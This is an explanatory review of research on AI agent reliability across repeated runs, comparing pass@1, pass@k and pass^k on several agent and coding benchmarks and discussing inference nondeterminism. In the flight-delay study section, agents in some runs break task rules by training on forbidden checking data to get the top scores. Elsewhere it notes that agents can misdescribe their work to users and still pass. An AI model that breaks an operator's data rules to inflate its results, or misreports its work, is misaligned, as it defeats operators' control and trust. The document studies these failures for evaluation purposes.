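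*ReliabilityBench* was designed to test aspects of reliability that repeating identical runs doesn't reveal. It has 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. In one travel task, the agent has to book Bob the cheapest flight from London to Paris, choosing between fares of 500 and 300. A program then checks that the database contains a confirmed reservation in Bob's name on the cheaper flight. The agent can use any sequence of steps to get to that result.

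The experiment used three versions of each request: the original, one with light changes such as synonyms and different date formats, and one that also had paraphrasing, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. In half the runs, the test program made roughly 15–20% of tool calls go wrong, through timeouts, incomplete data or refusals for sending too many requests. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each ran in two harnesses: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion, which adds a step where the model reflects on its failures. Each combination ran twice, for a total of 480 runs per model, and a separate test of individual faults added 320.

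Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the heaviest rewording, and GPT-4o's fell from 95% to 88.8%. Gemini's rate was 84% with both heavy rewording and tool faults.

The paper's abstract gives 96.9% as a single-run success rate, but a later caption gives it as the chance that two fault-free runs both succeed. The caption can't be right, because no whole number of successes in the 40 such pairs gives 96.9%. The figure does match 155 successes in the 160 runs that used the original wording, with and without faults. If that is what it measures, rewording increased Gemini's failures from 5 to 19 per 160 runs, a substantial rise even in a small experiment.

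The effect of tool faults is less clear. *ReliabilityBench* reports that they lowered success by 7.5 percentage points in ReAct and 10 in Reflexion. But in the separate test, runs with a mixture of faults succeeded 96.25% of the time, almost the same as the 96.9% above. Success in that test was lowest when tools refused calls because the agent had sent too many requests, at 93.75% compared with 98.75% for timeouts. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the difference is only four failures. It may be more useful to know that agents often abandoned a task after such a refusal when they could have waited and tried again. An operator can fix that in the harness without changing the model.

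The tasks were short, each combination was run only twice, and newer models have long since replaced the ones tested. The paper advises operators to expect 70–80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, but it has no production data to support this. It does show that a test can miss many failures if it uses only one wording of each task. This is a reason to run several versions of each task repeatedly, so the objection doesn't count against repeated runs.

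### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about how agents behave. If an agent that succeeds once nearly always succeeds again, the scores will be close and the choice between them will hardly matter. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, models' pass^3 scores were a third to a half of their pass@3 scores. Li and colleagues count system errors as failures, so some of the failures they report on business tasks may not come from the model. It also matters whether newer models are closing the gap. If they are rapidly becoming more consistent, an operator who insists on success in every run may only have to wait for the next release. Waiting won't help as much if they are mainly learning to solve harder tasks.

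Retries are valuable if something can catch a failure before it takes effect, and the average success rate is a good guide if no single failure is large enough to outweigh the gains from other runs. A coding agent that proposes patches to a well-tested project may meet both conditions, but an agent that sends payments may meet neither. A payment can be wrong in ways no automated check detects, and one large mistaken payment can cost more than all the successful runs have saved.

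## How often tool-using agents repeat a success

Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of the 507 business tasks in Thinkingbox, about 10,000 runs per model. With 20 runs per task, an evaluator can count the tasks an agent never failed instead of extrapolating from two or three attempts. The best two models succeeded in all 20 runs on just under half of the tasks. Others with similar average success rates did so on fewer than a fifth.

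### What the tasks involve

The tasks are set at five fictional organisations: an online retailer (98 tasks), a hotel-booking company (104), a car insurer (100), the internal IT desk of a digital bank (104), and the IT and HR desk of a consulting firm (101). Li and colleagues modelled the tasks on confidential support cases from real companies but invented the people and records. They don't claim the mix is representative of office work.

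Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a hotel task in which a guest with an open support ticket and no special requests on the booking asks for a quiet room. A second language model plays the guest and gives the booking reference and the exact preference (away from elevators and ice machines) only if the agent asks. To pass, the agent has to add the preference to the booking, close the ticket with the right resolution, and tell the guest that the room is subject to availability.

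The agent can take any steps in any order. A program compares the final database with the expected one, and any difference fails the run, including a duplicate ticket or a change to someone else's booking. A language model also checks the agent's final message in 30 of the 507 tasks. In the other 477, an agent can pass even if it describes its work wrongly to the user. The scores therefore measure how often the records are right, and customers may get an accurate answer less often than that.

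Hotel tasks take 8.8 actions on average, under a policy document of nearly 3,700 words. Retail tasks are the easiest, and take half as many actions under a policy of less than 1,000 words. Across 14 models, the average success rate was 58.8% in retail and 39.6% in hotel booking. Length doesn't fully explain the differences, because car insurance tasks need only 4.7 actions and the models did worst on them, averaging 33.2%. Li and colleagues suggest that models may be more familiar with online shopping.

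### Perfect records

The table shows eight of the models. Each row divides the 507 tasks into those the model passed in all 20 runs, those it passed in some, and those it never passed.

| Model | pass@1 | Passed all 20 runs | Passed some runs | Passed none | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 (47.5%) | 160 | 106 | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 (25.2%) | 334 | 45 | 91.1% |
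| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 (16.2%) | 358 | 67 | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 102 (20.1%) | 347 | 58 | 88.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 (45.6%) | 129 | 147 | 71.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 (13.4%) | 408 | 31 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 (7.5%) | 415 | 54 | 89.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.3% | 18 (3.6%) | 411 | 78 | 84.6% |

The averages of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are about one percentage point apart, which is within the margin of error, but Opus 5 had a perfect record on nearly twice as many tasks. GPT-6 Astra's average is slightly lower than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but Astra had a perfect record on more than twice as many tasks. All the models ran in the same harness with the same prompts, so the ranking could change in a different harness.

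Li and colleagues also publish a pass^20 figure for each model. They describe these figures as plug-in estimates, but they don't all seem to use the same estimator. The plug-in estimate for GPT-5.4 is 30.62%, while the model passed 25.25% of tasks in all 20 runs. The estimate is higher because it gives partial credit for tasks the model passed almost every time. Microsoft reports the 25.25% figure for the same runs.

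For Claude Opus 5, however, the published 47.53% is almost certainly a count. It matches 241 out of 507 tasks, and the plug-in estimate would be higher unless Opus 5 had no near misses on any of its other tasks. Kimi-K3's published 17.60% is a plug-in estimate, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Kimi-K3's count is 68 tasks, or 13.41%, so the gap between the two models' counts is wider than the gap between their published figures. GPT-6 Astra's published 46.89% is also a plug-in estimate. Its count is 45.56%, ten tasks behind Opus 5. The 95% confidence interval for each model is about four percentage points either way, so this difference could easily be due to the choice of tasks.

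### How widely success rates vary between tasks

If GPT-5.4 had the same 65.36% chance of passing every task on each attempt, it would be expected to pass all 20 attempts on only 0.02% of the 507 tasks, or about a tenth of one task. It actually passed all 20 on 128 tasks and none on 45, so its success rate varies widely across tasks.

On the 334 tasks in between, GPT-5.4 succeeded in about 61% of runs. At that rate, 20 successes in a row are practically impossible. An operator who wants repeatable results from GPT-5.4 would have to find tasks like the 128 and assign it only those.

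The contrast is sharpest between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, whose averages are less than one percentage point apart. Astra got the same result in all 20 runs on 378 of the 507 tasks (75%), so it is fairly close to the split agent in the first section. Kimi-K3 did so on only 99 tasks (20%). It passed more tasks at least once than any other model, but it also failed most of those tasks at least once.

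With a perfect checker and 20 attempts, Kimi-K3 would complete 94% of the tasks, compared with 71% for Astra. For unattended work without a checker, the relevant figure is the number of tasks an agent never failed, which was 231 for Astra and 68 for Kimi-K3.

A similar contrast appears between two older models. In Microsoft's account of the first 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 37.91% and Kimi-K2.6 averaged 37.66%. Opus had a perfect record on 70 tasks (13.81%) and Kimi on 16 (3.16%), although Kimi passed 84% of tasks at least once and Opus only 70%. Li and colleagues have since lowered Opus's average to 32.09% and raised the number of tasks it never passed from 152 to 222, but it still has 70 perfect records. This strengthens the contrast, because Opus now has a lower average than Kimi but more than four times as many perfect records.

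These results help an operator only if they can tell in advance which tasks an agent will always pass. Knowing the type of business isn't enough, because no model succeeded in more than 82% of runs in any of the five settings. Kimi-K3 reached that rate in retail, while Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of retail runs and 50% of hotel runs. An operator would have to divide the work into narrower categories, perhaps address changes, refunds and cancellations, and test several versions of each.

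Ranking the models by worst-task rate would also change the order. If each of the five settings counts as a task type, GPT-5.4 did worst in consulting, at 54.6%, and Opus 5 did worst in hotel booking, at 50.0%. The standard errors are about four points, so this gap doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is better, but Opus 5's large lead in perfect records clearly doesn't carry over to each model's worst setting.

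### Analytical tasks that agents fail every time

Most models pass most tasks in Thinkingbox at least once, but the share is much lower in *DMAIC-Bench*. Its 97 tasks come from industrial quality control, and in each one the agent has to work out from its own results whether the next stage of an analysis is justified. Thirteen models from six providers attempted every task three times. Depending on the model, they solved 23% to 37% of the tasks at least once and 10% to 29% on all three attempts. These figures can't be compared with the Thinkingbox ones, because three successes in a row are much easier than 20.

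In one set of tasks, factory inspectors accept or reject circuit boards by eye. Before analysing the rejection rate, the agent has to check that the inspectors agree with an answer key, using a threshold of 0.60 for Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. In one version, kappa is 0.46 at first and 0.55 after the factory rewrites its criteria. The inspections are still unreliable, so the agent should stop and recommend checking the boards with an instrument. In another version, the rewrite raises kappa to 0.94, and the agent should continue.

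In the version where they should stop, all 13 models calculated both kappa values correctly. On their first attempt, all 13 then analysed the rejection rate anyway.

The same thing happened across *DMAIC-Bench*, which pairs decisions so that the agent is at the same point in the same workflow and only the data differ. The agents chose correctly 92% of the time when the data allowed them to continue, but 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. They fairly consistently made the same choice, nearly always continuing, so retries would help little.

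When the prompt explained that a justified stop counts as finishing the task, GPT-6 Astra's correct decisions to stop or change course rose from 23% to 79%, but its correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 models stayed below 50% on decisions to stop. Clear stopping rules may therefore make an agent more reliable, but operators will need to test that it still finishes the work it should.

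Some of the failures result from how the benchmark is scored. *DMAIC-Bench* counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent's report warns readers not to rely on it. Certified quality-control experts reviewed a sample that included 32 such errors. In 17, the report drew a conclusion that the data ruled out or recommended an action based on it. In the other 15, the agent left the invalid result out of its conclusions or used an alternative the experts accepted. By the experts' standard, agents correctly handled 50% of the decisions to stop, compared with 17% under the automatic scoring of the same sample. The 50% figure is probably more relevant to a manager who reads only the report.

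### What changes from one run to the next

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared the tool calls in 1,140 runs to find out whether agents use a different sequence of tools each time or the same sequence with different inputs, which success rates don't show. Six models attempted each of 19 office tasks ten times. In one task, the agent had to find Alice's email address and tell her that a meeting had moved to 3 pm. The ten tools always gave the same output for the same input, and there was no simulated user, so the differences between runs could not come from either source. The models were from the era of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and all ran at temperature one.

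Yagubyan compared each pair of runs using two measures. The first is the similarity of the tool sequences, calculated by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from one. The second is the share of arguments, such as the search term or date, that were identical in matching calls. On average, the tool sequences scored 0.87 and the arguments 0.69, so the agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order but often gave them different arguments. Their final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

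The gap between the two scores somewhat overstates the real difference, because when two runs call different tools at the same step, the second measure also counts their arguments as completely different.

Overall, 77.1% of the runs were correct. A model succeeded 90.2% of the time on tasks where its tool sequences were at least 90% similar across runs, and 61.2% of the time on tasks where they were less similar. Similarity of arguments was not significantly related to success, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is "benign".

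That conclusion may depend on how the runs were graded. Yagubyan's grader checks that the agent used the required tools, that a few key arguments match a pattern, and that the final answer contains the expected kind of content, so an agent can search for either "Alice" or "alice". Thinkingbox compares every field in the database. In 78% of the failed runs that Li and colleagues examined, at least one field had the wrong value. An operator therefore can't conclude much about variation in refund amounts from harmless variation in search terms.

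Stable tool choices may not themselves make an agent succeed, since vague tasks, such as "Get me ready for the investor call", could cause both varied tool sequences and failure. Tool sequences were less consistent on Yagubyan's deliberately ambiguous tasks than on the others (0.79 versus 0.89), and so were arguments (0.52 versus 0.72). Yagubyan recommends making instructions clearer before switching to another model, which seems sensible, although the experiment didn't test clearer versions of the same tasks.

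Yagubyan also suggests monitoring an agent by comparing its first two tool calls with those of a known good run, since 60% of differences first appeared in those calls. But even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, so many runs consisted mostly of their first two calls. Agents in Thinkingbox typically make about ten calls per task, so their runs have many more chances to diverge after the second call.

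### Failures that come from the benchmark

An agent can also fail a run because the simulated user makes something up, the answer key is wrong, or the grader misjudges the result. A few of these errors hardly affect the average score, but they can greatly reduce the chance that an agent passes every run. The table shows how an agent that never makes a mistake would score if the benchmark wrongly failed a few of its runs at random.

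| Runs wrongly failed | pass@1 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 82% |
| 3% | 97% | 54% |
| 5% | 95% | 36% |

An evaluator who accepts a 3% error rate in a benchmark that reports averages should therefore be much stricter about one that reports pass^20.

Thinkingbox simulates the user with a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, at a temperature of 0.3. As in τ-bench, the simulated user's wording varies from run to run, so Li and colleagues describe their results as reliability over a range of conversations, not repetitions of one fixed dialogue. But the simulated user's messages can also include claims that have no basis in the task, which is a fault in the test.

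To measure this, they had two language models review 19,390 of the simulated users' replies. The models flagged 6.3% as unsupported. Two people then checked 60 flagged replies and 60 approved ones without seeing the models' labels. Both people agreed with the models on all the approved replies, but each confirmed only about half of the flagged ones. The true rate may therefore be nearer 3%, although the sample is small.

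About 10% of the conversations contained at least one flagged reply. If half of these were real errors and each one spoiled the run, the simulator would cause about 5% of runs to fail, and even a perfect agent would succeed in every run on only 36% of tasks. Claude Opus 5 did so on 47.5%, so the errors can't have spoiled that many of its runs. Only 1.7% of the replies in its conversations were flagged, compared with 10.4% for GPT-5.4.

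Part of Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.4 might therefore come from simulator errors. This might not be unfair to GPT-5.4, because an agent that asks for information the customer doesn't have gives the simulator more chances to invent an answer. Simulator errors don't explain why Kimi-K2.6 is less consistent than Claude Opus 4.6, because the reviewers flagged fewer replies in Kimi-K2.6's conversations (1.1%) than in Opus 4.6's (5.7%).

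Unlike many real customers, the simulated users also never misremember a detail, change their minds or lose patience. Agents may therefore repeat a success less reliably with real customers than their Thinkingbox results suggest, even if some of the benchmark failures aren't the agents' fault.

Answer keys can be wrong surprisingly often. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. The other 24 had problems such as wrong passenger details in the answer key, a key that required the agent to cancel a flight against policy, an ambiguous request, or a travel date that had already passed.

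A wrong answer key usually makes a good agent look incapable, not inconsistent. If the key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids, an agent that always follows the policy will fail every run, which lowers pass@1, pass@k and pass^k together. An ambiguous task can make a good agent look inconsistent. If the agent interprets the task differently from run to run, it will match the key on some runs and not others, even if both interpretations are reasonable.

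Agents are still inconsistent on the 26 tasks that remain after the faulty ones are removed. Princeton scored 13 agents between 0.31 and 0.77 for outcome consistency, where 1 means every run of a task ended the same way. The agent with the highest success rate, 83.1%, also had the highest consistency score. But the second most consistent agent succeeded only 32.1% of the time, so its consistency came mostly from failing the same tasks repeatedly.

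Li and colleagues checked every Thinkingbox task by hand and left out those with more than one defensible outcome. Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 of the tasks at least once, so at least 116 of the 147 that GPT-6 Astra never passed were possible. This suggests that impossible tasks don't explain most of Astra's consistent failures. It doesn't prove that the answer keys are right, since an agent can match a wrong key by making the same mistake.

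Language models that grade results are another possible source of inconsistency. If a grader accepts a message in one run and rejects an equivalent message in the next, the agent's pass^k falls even though its work is equally good. In Thinkingbox this could affect only the 30 tasks (about 6%) in which a model checks the final message. Inconsistent grading would matter more in a benchmark that used model graders throughout. *DMAIC-Bench* tried three language models as judges of the agents' reports. The judges agreed only moderately with the human experts, and they disagreed with each other about how often the agents had correctly decided to stop. Evaluators can measure part of this problem by having a model grader score the same saved run several times.

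## How often coding agents repeat a success, and why identical runs diverge

Unlike the customer-service benchmarks, coding benchmarks have no simulated customer who might invent details. A program usually decides whether a run passes, so inconsistent grading is less of a concern. Identical runs still end differently, and researchers have compared coding runs token by token to find where they diverge.

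### Ten runs on 500 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues made ten passes through SWE-Bench-Verified with each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 runs of individual tasks. The table shows two of the twelve combinations, each at the temperature the model's developers recommend. The last column is the estimated share of tasks on which five runs would all succeed or all fail.

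| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | Five runs end the same way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 62.6% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 72.9% |

After one success, the chance that the next four runs also succeed (pass^5 divided by pass@1) is 77% for Devstral-2 and 45% for DeepSWE-preview. If every task were equally hard for them, pass^5 would be much lower than it is, at 10% for Devstral-2 and 0.5% for DeepSWE-preview. Like the business agents in Thinkingbox, both solve a core of tasks almost every time.

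The scaffold seems to account for some of the inconsistency. Giving Devstral-2 five attempts instead of one raised its score by 12.7 percentage points in nano-agent, the minimal scaffold, and by 24.9 points, from 35.4% to 60.3%, in R2E-Gym at temperature zero. The model could evidently solve many of the tasks in R2E-Gym, but much less dependably than in nano-agent. An operator who finds a gap this wide might try another scaffold before paying for another model.

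The 24.9-point gap is the largest between pass@5 and pass@1, although Bjarnason and colleagues describe it in their introduction as the largest between best-case and worst-case performance. The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is wider, at 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview in the table.

All three models are open-weight and well below the current frontier. The benchmark is also flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on an audit of 138 SWE-Bench-Verified tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct fixes. Such a test can make a good agent look incapable or, if it accepts only some correct fixes, inconsistent. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which could make them look more capable and consistent than they are, because an agent that remembers a fix will probably produce it every time. The percentages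 in the table are therefore rough, but faulty tests alone seem unlikely to produce gaps this large.

The benchmark average also varies between sweeps, though less than the results on individual tasks. DeepSWE-preview's ten sweeps in nano-agent ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%, and the gap between the best and worst sweep ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across the twelve combinations. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs about nine sweeps per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, and 36 for a one-point difference. These sweep counts apply only to comparisons on these 500 tasks.

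### From one changed token to a failed patch

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token it could write next. At temperature zero, identical scores would produce identical text.

In practice the scores differ very slightly from run to run. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. If a computer starts with 10^20, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets zero, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts first and then adds, it gets 0.1.

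*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues that the order of calculations varies mainly because the load on the server varies. A server handles requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch rises and falls with traffic. The server organises its calculations differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. Other people's requests can therefore affect which token an agent writes next. Many people assume instead that the order varies because a graphics processor does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order, but the article argues that this is not the main cause. Willison (2025), a developer who discussed the work on his blog, found the argument convincing and quotes its warning that servers running on other types of processor have the same problem.

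Most of these rounding differences have no effect because one token is usually far more probable than the rest. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the model chooses every later token based partly on that one. If the new wording leads to a different tool call, the tool returns different information, and the two runs work from different evidence from then on.

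Bjarnason and colleagues trace this divergence in two runs of a task from Django, a framework for building websites. The task is to change the Paginator class, which splits long lists into pages, so that a program can loop over the pages directly. Both runs used the model Qwen3-32B in nano-agent at temperature zero, and their first 93 tokens were identical. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

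The first run searched a single file, whose location it had guessed correctly. It then inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and it failed. The second run searched the whole directory, looked at more of the code, put the method in the right place and passed.

One pair of runs can't establish that the wording at token 94 decided the result. The first run found the right file and failed because of a later mistake. It might have made the same mistake after the other wording, or avoided it on another try with the same wording. To find out, someone would have to restart the agent many times from each version of token 94 and compare the success rates.

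Early differences between runs are far more common than different outcomes. In nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview's runs typically diverged at the fifth token at its normal temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero, both within about the first 1% of a run. On nearly three quarters of the tasks, though, five runs by Devstral-2 would all have the same outcome. Agents can usually reach the same result by different routes, and the route matters mainly on tasks where some routes fail.

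The environment can also send runs in different directions. Yang, Yang and Liu (2026), in *WatchPoint*, tested coding agents that build web applications and found three such causes in their logs:

- A development server takes longer to start in one run than in another. If the agent contacts it too early, the connection fails and the agent goes looking for a fault.
- A slow network pushes a step past its time limit in one run but not in another.
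- The computer lists files in a different order, so the agent edits a different file first.

Yang and colleagues probably go too far in attributing the variation in their results to causes like these and not to the model. In the Django example, the two runs diverged before either had called a tool, so differences in the model's own output can be enough to cause variation.

### What temperature zero achieves

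Setting the temperature to zero delays the first difference between runs, but it did not make the agents' scores steadier. Bjarnason and colleagues tested six pairs of model and scaffold. The spread between sweeps did not shrink at temperature zero for any pair, and it was somewhat larger for four, though with ten sweeps per combination the increases could be chance. The effect on the success rate was clearer for DeepSWE-preview, whose average in R2E-Gym fell from 34.4% at temperature one to 19.2% at temperature zero. Devstral-2's average hardly changed in either scaffold. An operator who sets the temperature to zero for repeatability may therefore lower the agent's success rate without making its results more repeatable.

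Thinking Machines Lab has published code intended to keep the arithmetic the same at any batch size. Only the server's operator can install it, so a company that uses a hosted model depends on its provider. Private hardware alone doesn't prevent variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran two of their three models on their own machines and still saw it.

Exact repeatability would help a developer reproduce a fault, but it would not by itself make an agent more reliable at its job. If the arithmetic and the environment never varied, every agent would always succeed on some tasks and always fail on the rest, like the split agent. But the Django runs suggest that very small changes can lead an agent to take different steps, so it could still succeed with one wording of a request and fail with another.

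### Tasks that flip between two runs

Many papers report two sweeps through a benchmark without giving pass^2. An evaluator can work it out from the average success rate and the number of tasks that flip, meaning that they pass in one sweep and fail in the other. For a task with success rate p:

```
chance of a flip              = 2p(1 − p)
chance that both runs succeed = p² = p − p(1 − p)
```

The second line is p minus half the first. Averaging over all the tasks gives:

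```
pass^2 = pass@1 − (share of tasks that flip) / 2
```

The same result follows from counting. If one sweep has a successes and the other has b, then a + b counts each task that passed in both sweeps twice and each flipped task once. Subtracting the number of flipped tasks and halving the remainder gives the number of tasks that passed both times. The formula is exact for any two sweeps over the same tasks, even if the runs are not independent, as long as pass@1 is the average of the two sweeps. Adding half the share of flipped tasks to pass@1, instead of subtracting it, gives pass@2.

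In *WatchPoint*, Yang and colleagues ran the model MiniMax M2.7 twice at temperature zero on Web-Bench, a set of 50 web projects, each with 20 tasks that build on one another. Its first-attempt success rates were close, at 18.0% and 16.4%, but 113 of the 980 tasks they compared (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other. Subtracting half of that 11.5% from the average success rate of 17.2% gives a pass^2, the share of tasks passed in both runs, of about 11.4%. A task that the agent passed in one run therefore had about a 66% chance of passing in the other.

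For a second model, GLM-5, the success rates were 25.0% and 22.0%, and 104 of 820 tasks flipped. That gives a pass^2 of about 17% and a 73% chance of repeating a success. These estimates are rougher because the flips cover only 41 of the 50 projects, while the success rates cover all 50.

The importance of an 11.5% flip rate depends on how often the agent succeeds. At that rate, about 6% of successes would fail to repeat for an agent with a pass@1 of 90%, compared with a third for MiniMax M2.7.

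Some of the 113 flips probably come from differences in the help the agent received, though Yang and colleagues treat them all as noise. They do so because the two sweeps differed only in the help given after a failed first attempt. In one sweep the agent saw the test errors, and in the other it also got a diagnosis from WatchPoint, their system for inspecting the running application. But Web-Bench stops a project when the agent fails the same task twice and counts the remaining tasks as failures, so help with an early task can determine whether the agent reaches the later ones. In one project, WatchPoint's diagnosis helped the agent pass an early task, which let it reach eight more.

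Chance clearly produced many of the other flips, because results also flipped in types of project for which Yang and colleagues had turned WatchPoint off. The first-attempt rate fell from 25% to zero between the sweeps in a project using the web framework Fastify, and from 50% to 25% in one using the database library Sequelize.

Because of the stopping rule, one bad step can also cause many flips. In a project called "table", the agent passed seven tasks on the first attempt in one sweep and none in the other. The 66% therefore applies to chains of dependent tasks, and the same agent might repeat its successes more often on separate ones. The figure for chains may be more useful to an operator who plans to leave an agent working through a long project.

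### Newer models on harder tasks

There are far fewer repeated runs of frontier models on difficult coding work, partly because each run can take hours. In *ChiProgramBench*, Gou, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave six models 18 tasks in which the agent has to rebuild a chip. The agent can set the input pins of a simulated circuit and read the outputs, but it can't look inside. It then submits its own circuit, which passes only if the outputs match the original's on every clock cycle of every hidden test. Each model had two runs of up to six hours per task with anonymous pins, and two more with a description of the circuit and each pin.

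Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 passed often enough for their consistency to mean much.

| | Runs passed, of 36 | Tasks passed twice, of 18 | Tasks that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, anonymous pins | 12 | 5 (27.8%) | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, described pins | 16 | 7 (38.9%) | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, anonymous pins | 14 | 6 (33.3%) | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, described pins | 14 | 6 (33.3%) | 2 |

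The last column comes from the flip formula. For 48 of the 56 successful runs in the table, the other run of the same task also succeeded, so these models repeated a success about 86% of the time. This is higher than the Web-Bench figures, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. The samples are also tiny. Astra's rise from 27.8% to 38.9% is a difference of two tasks out of 18, and the lower figure, five successes out of 18, is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 53%.

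Two of the circuits show why an operator needs to know whether an agent's failures vary between runs or recur in every run. On an accelerator for language models, one Astra run in each setting passed all 138 tests, and its circuit was more than twice as efficient as the reference on a combined measure of power, speed and size. The other run in each setting failed five tests. A second attempt would help there, if the operator had the tests. On a network circuit, all four of Astra's submissions scored above 99% but failed the same two tests. Repeating the run didn't help, but changing the model might have, since Claude Opus 5.5 passed those two tests in all four of its runs.

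Differences between leading models can also be smaller than the variation between runs. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on extending a web application through ten successive requests, with three runs for each of 14 models. On a scale from zero to one, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.694 and Kimi K3 scored 0.684. Nukrai and colleagues decline to rank the two because the gap is within the variation between runs. Each test was fully passed in at least one run, so impossible tests can't explain why both models fell about 0.3 short of a perfect score.

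### Fifty-two runs of one job

The results of much real work vary in quality rather than being either right or wrong. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents the same job of this kind 584 times. The agent starts with a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and has to improve it. The researchers score the improved program on a million flights that the agent never sees. The score is the chance that the program rates a late flight as more likely to be late than a punctual one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The starting program scores 0.7148.

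The main experiment combined three harnesses with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Excluding runs that broke the rules, the pairings' average scores differed by at most 0.0095, which is less than the typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing (0.0107). If an evaluator compares two harnesses on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the worse one scores higher 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the harnesses apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

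GLM-5.3 scored 0.0091 higher on average than the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, at about fifteen times the list price. With a single run of each, the smaller model would have scored higher 28% of the time.

When work is scored by degree rather than as pass or fail, an agent's pass^k depends heavily on what the evaluator counts as success. GLM-5.3 Flash, run in the OpenCode harness, followed the rules and beat the starting program in 51 of 52 runs. If that counts as success, the chance of ten successes in a row is 82%. If success requires a score of 0.74, only about half of the same runs succeed, and the chance falls to about 0.1%.

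### When the best-looking run broke the rules

The task's rules allowed the agent to use one set of labelled flights for training and another only for checking its progress. They also required it to predict each flight without using information from the other flights in the batch. Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke one of these rules. Five trained on the flights meant for checking, and five calculated features from the batch they were scoring. These ten runs produced the seven highest scores in the experiment, the best being 0.8293. The best score by a run that followed the rules was 0.7695.

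None of the ten runs had access to the hidden flights, so the scores are real. Some of the improvement may be genuine, since a program trained on more recent data can predict better. But the score won't show whether a run used data that the operator had forbidden, perhaps for legal reasons.

This makes retrying riskier if the operator simply keeps the run with the best score. Three runs picked at random from the 312 have about a 7% chance of including at least one of those seven, and ten runs have about a 20% chance.

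The remedy is to check each run against the rules before comparing scores. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did this by tracing where each delivered program got its data and reading the code wherever the trace raised a flag. With that check, keeping the best of three runs raised the median score from 0.7412 to 0.7493, and keeping the best of ten raised it to 0.7548. Extra attempts mainly protected against a bad run, since the gain was larger at the bottom of the range. A single run has a 5% chance of scoring below 0.7220, while the best of three has a 5% chance of scoring below 0.7355.

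Their traces detect only the two violations they knew about, so an agent that broke the rules in some other way would have passed. They suggest making violations impossible where an operator can, for example by letting the agent submit predictions for scoring without seeing the answers.

The check also has to measure what the operator will need later. The flights used to check progress and the hidden flights both came from 2006. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then tried the same programs on flights from 2007, the average improvement over the starting program shrank by two thirds, and the benefit of keeping the best of three runs fell from 0.0081 to 0.0022. None of the 446 programs that followed the rules scored below the starting program on the 2006 flights, but 33 did on the 2007 flights. If an operator had let the agents replace the original program without further review, about one replacement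 in fourteen would have made the following year's predictions worse.

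## Whether more capable models repeat their successes more often

An operator who finds today's agents too inconsistent could wait for more capable ones. One view is that inconsistency will disappear as accuracy approaches 100%, because an agent that never fails succeeds on every run. The opposing view is that average success can rise substantially while results on individual tasks still vary from run to run.

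Arithmetic settles the extreme cases. For 20 runs, each average success rate keeps pass^20 between these limits:

| pass@1 | Lowest possible pass^20 | Highest possible pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 80% |
| 90% | 12% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.9% |

At 99.9%, it hardly matters how the failures are spread across tasks. At 80%, it matters more than anything else.

Rabanser and colleagues dispute the claim that capability makes reliability redundant. They accept that a perfectly accurate model is automatically consistent, but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They argue that an operator of an imperfect model still needs to know whether it fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones.

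They also expect models to stay well short of 100% because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. This is a weaker argument, because an operator's job doesn't get harder when a new benchmark comes out. An agent could process 99.9% of a company's invoices correctly while failing half the tasks in the latest benchmark.

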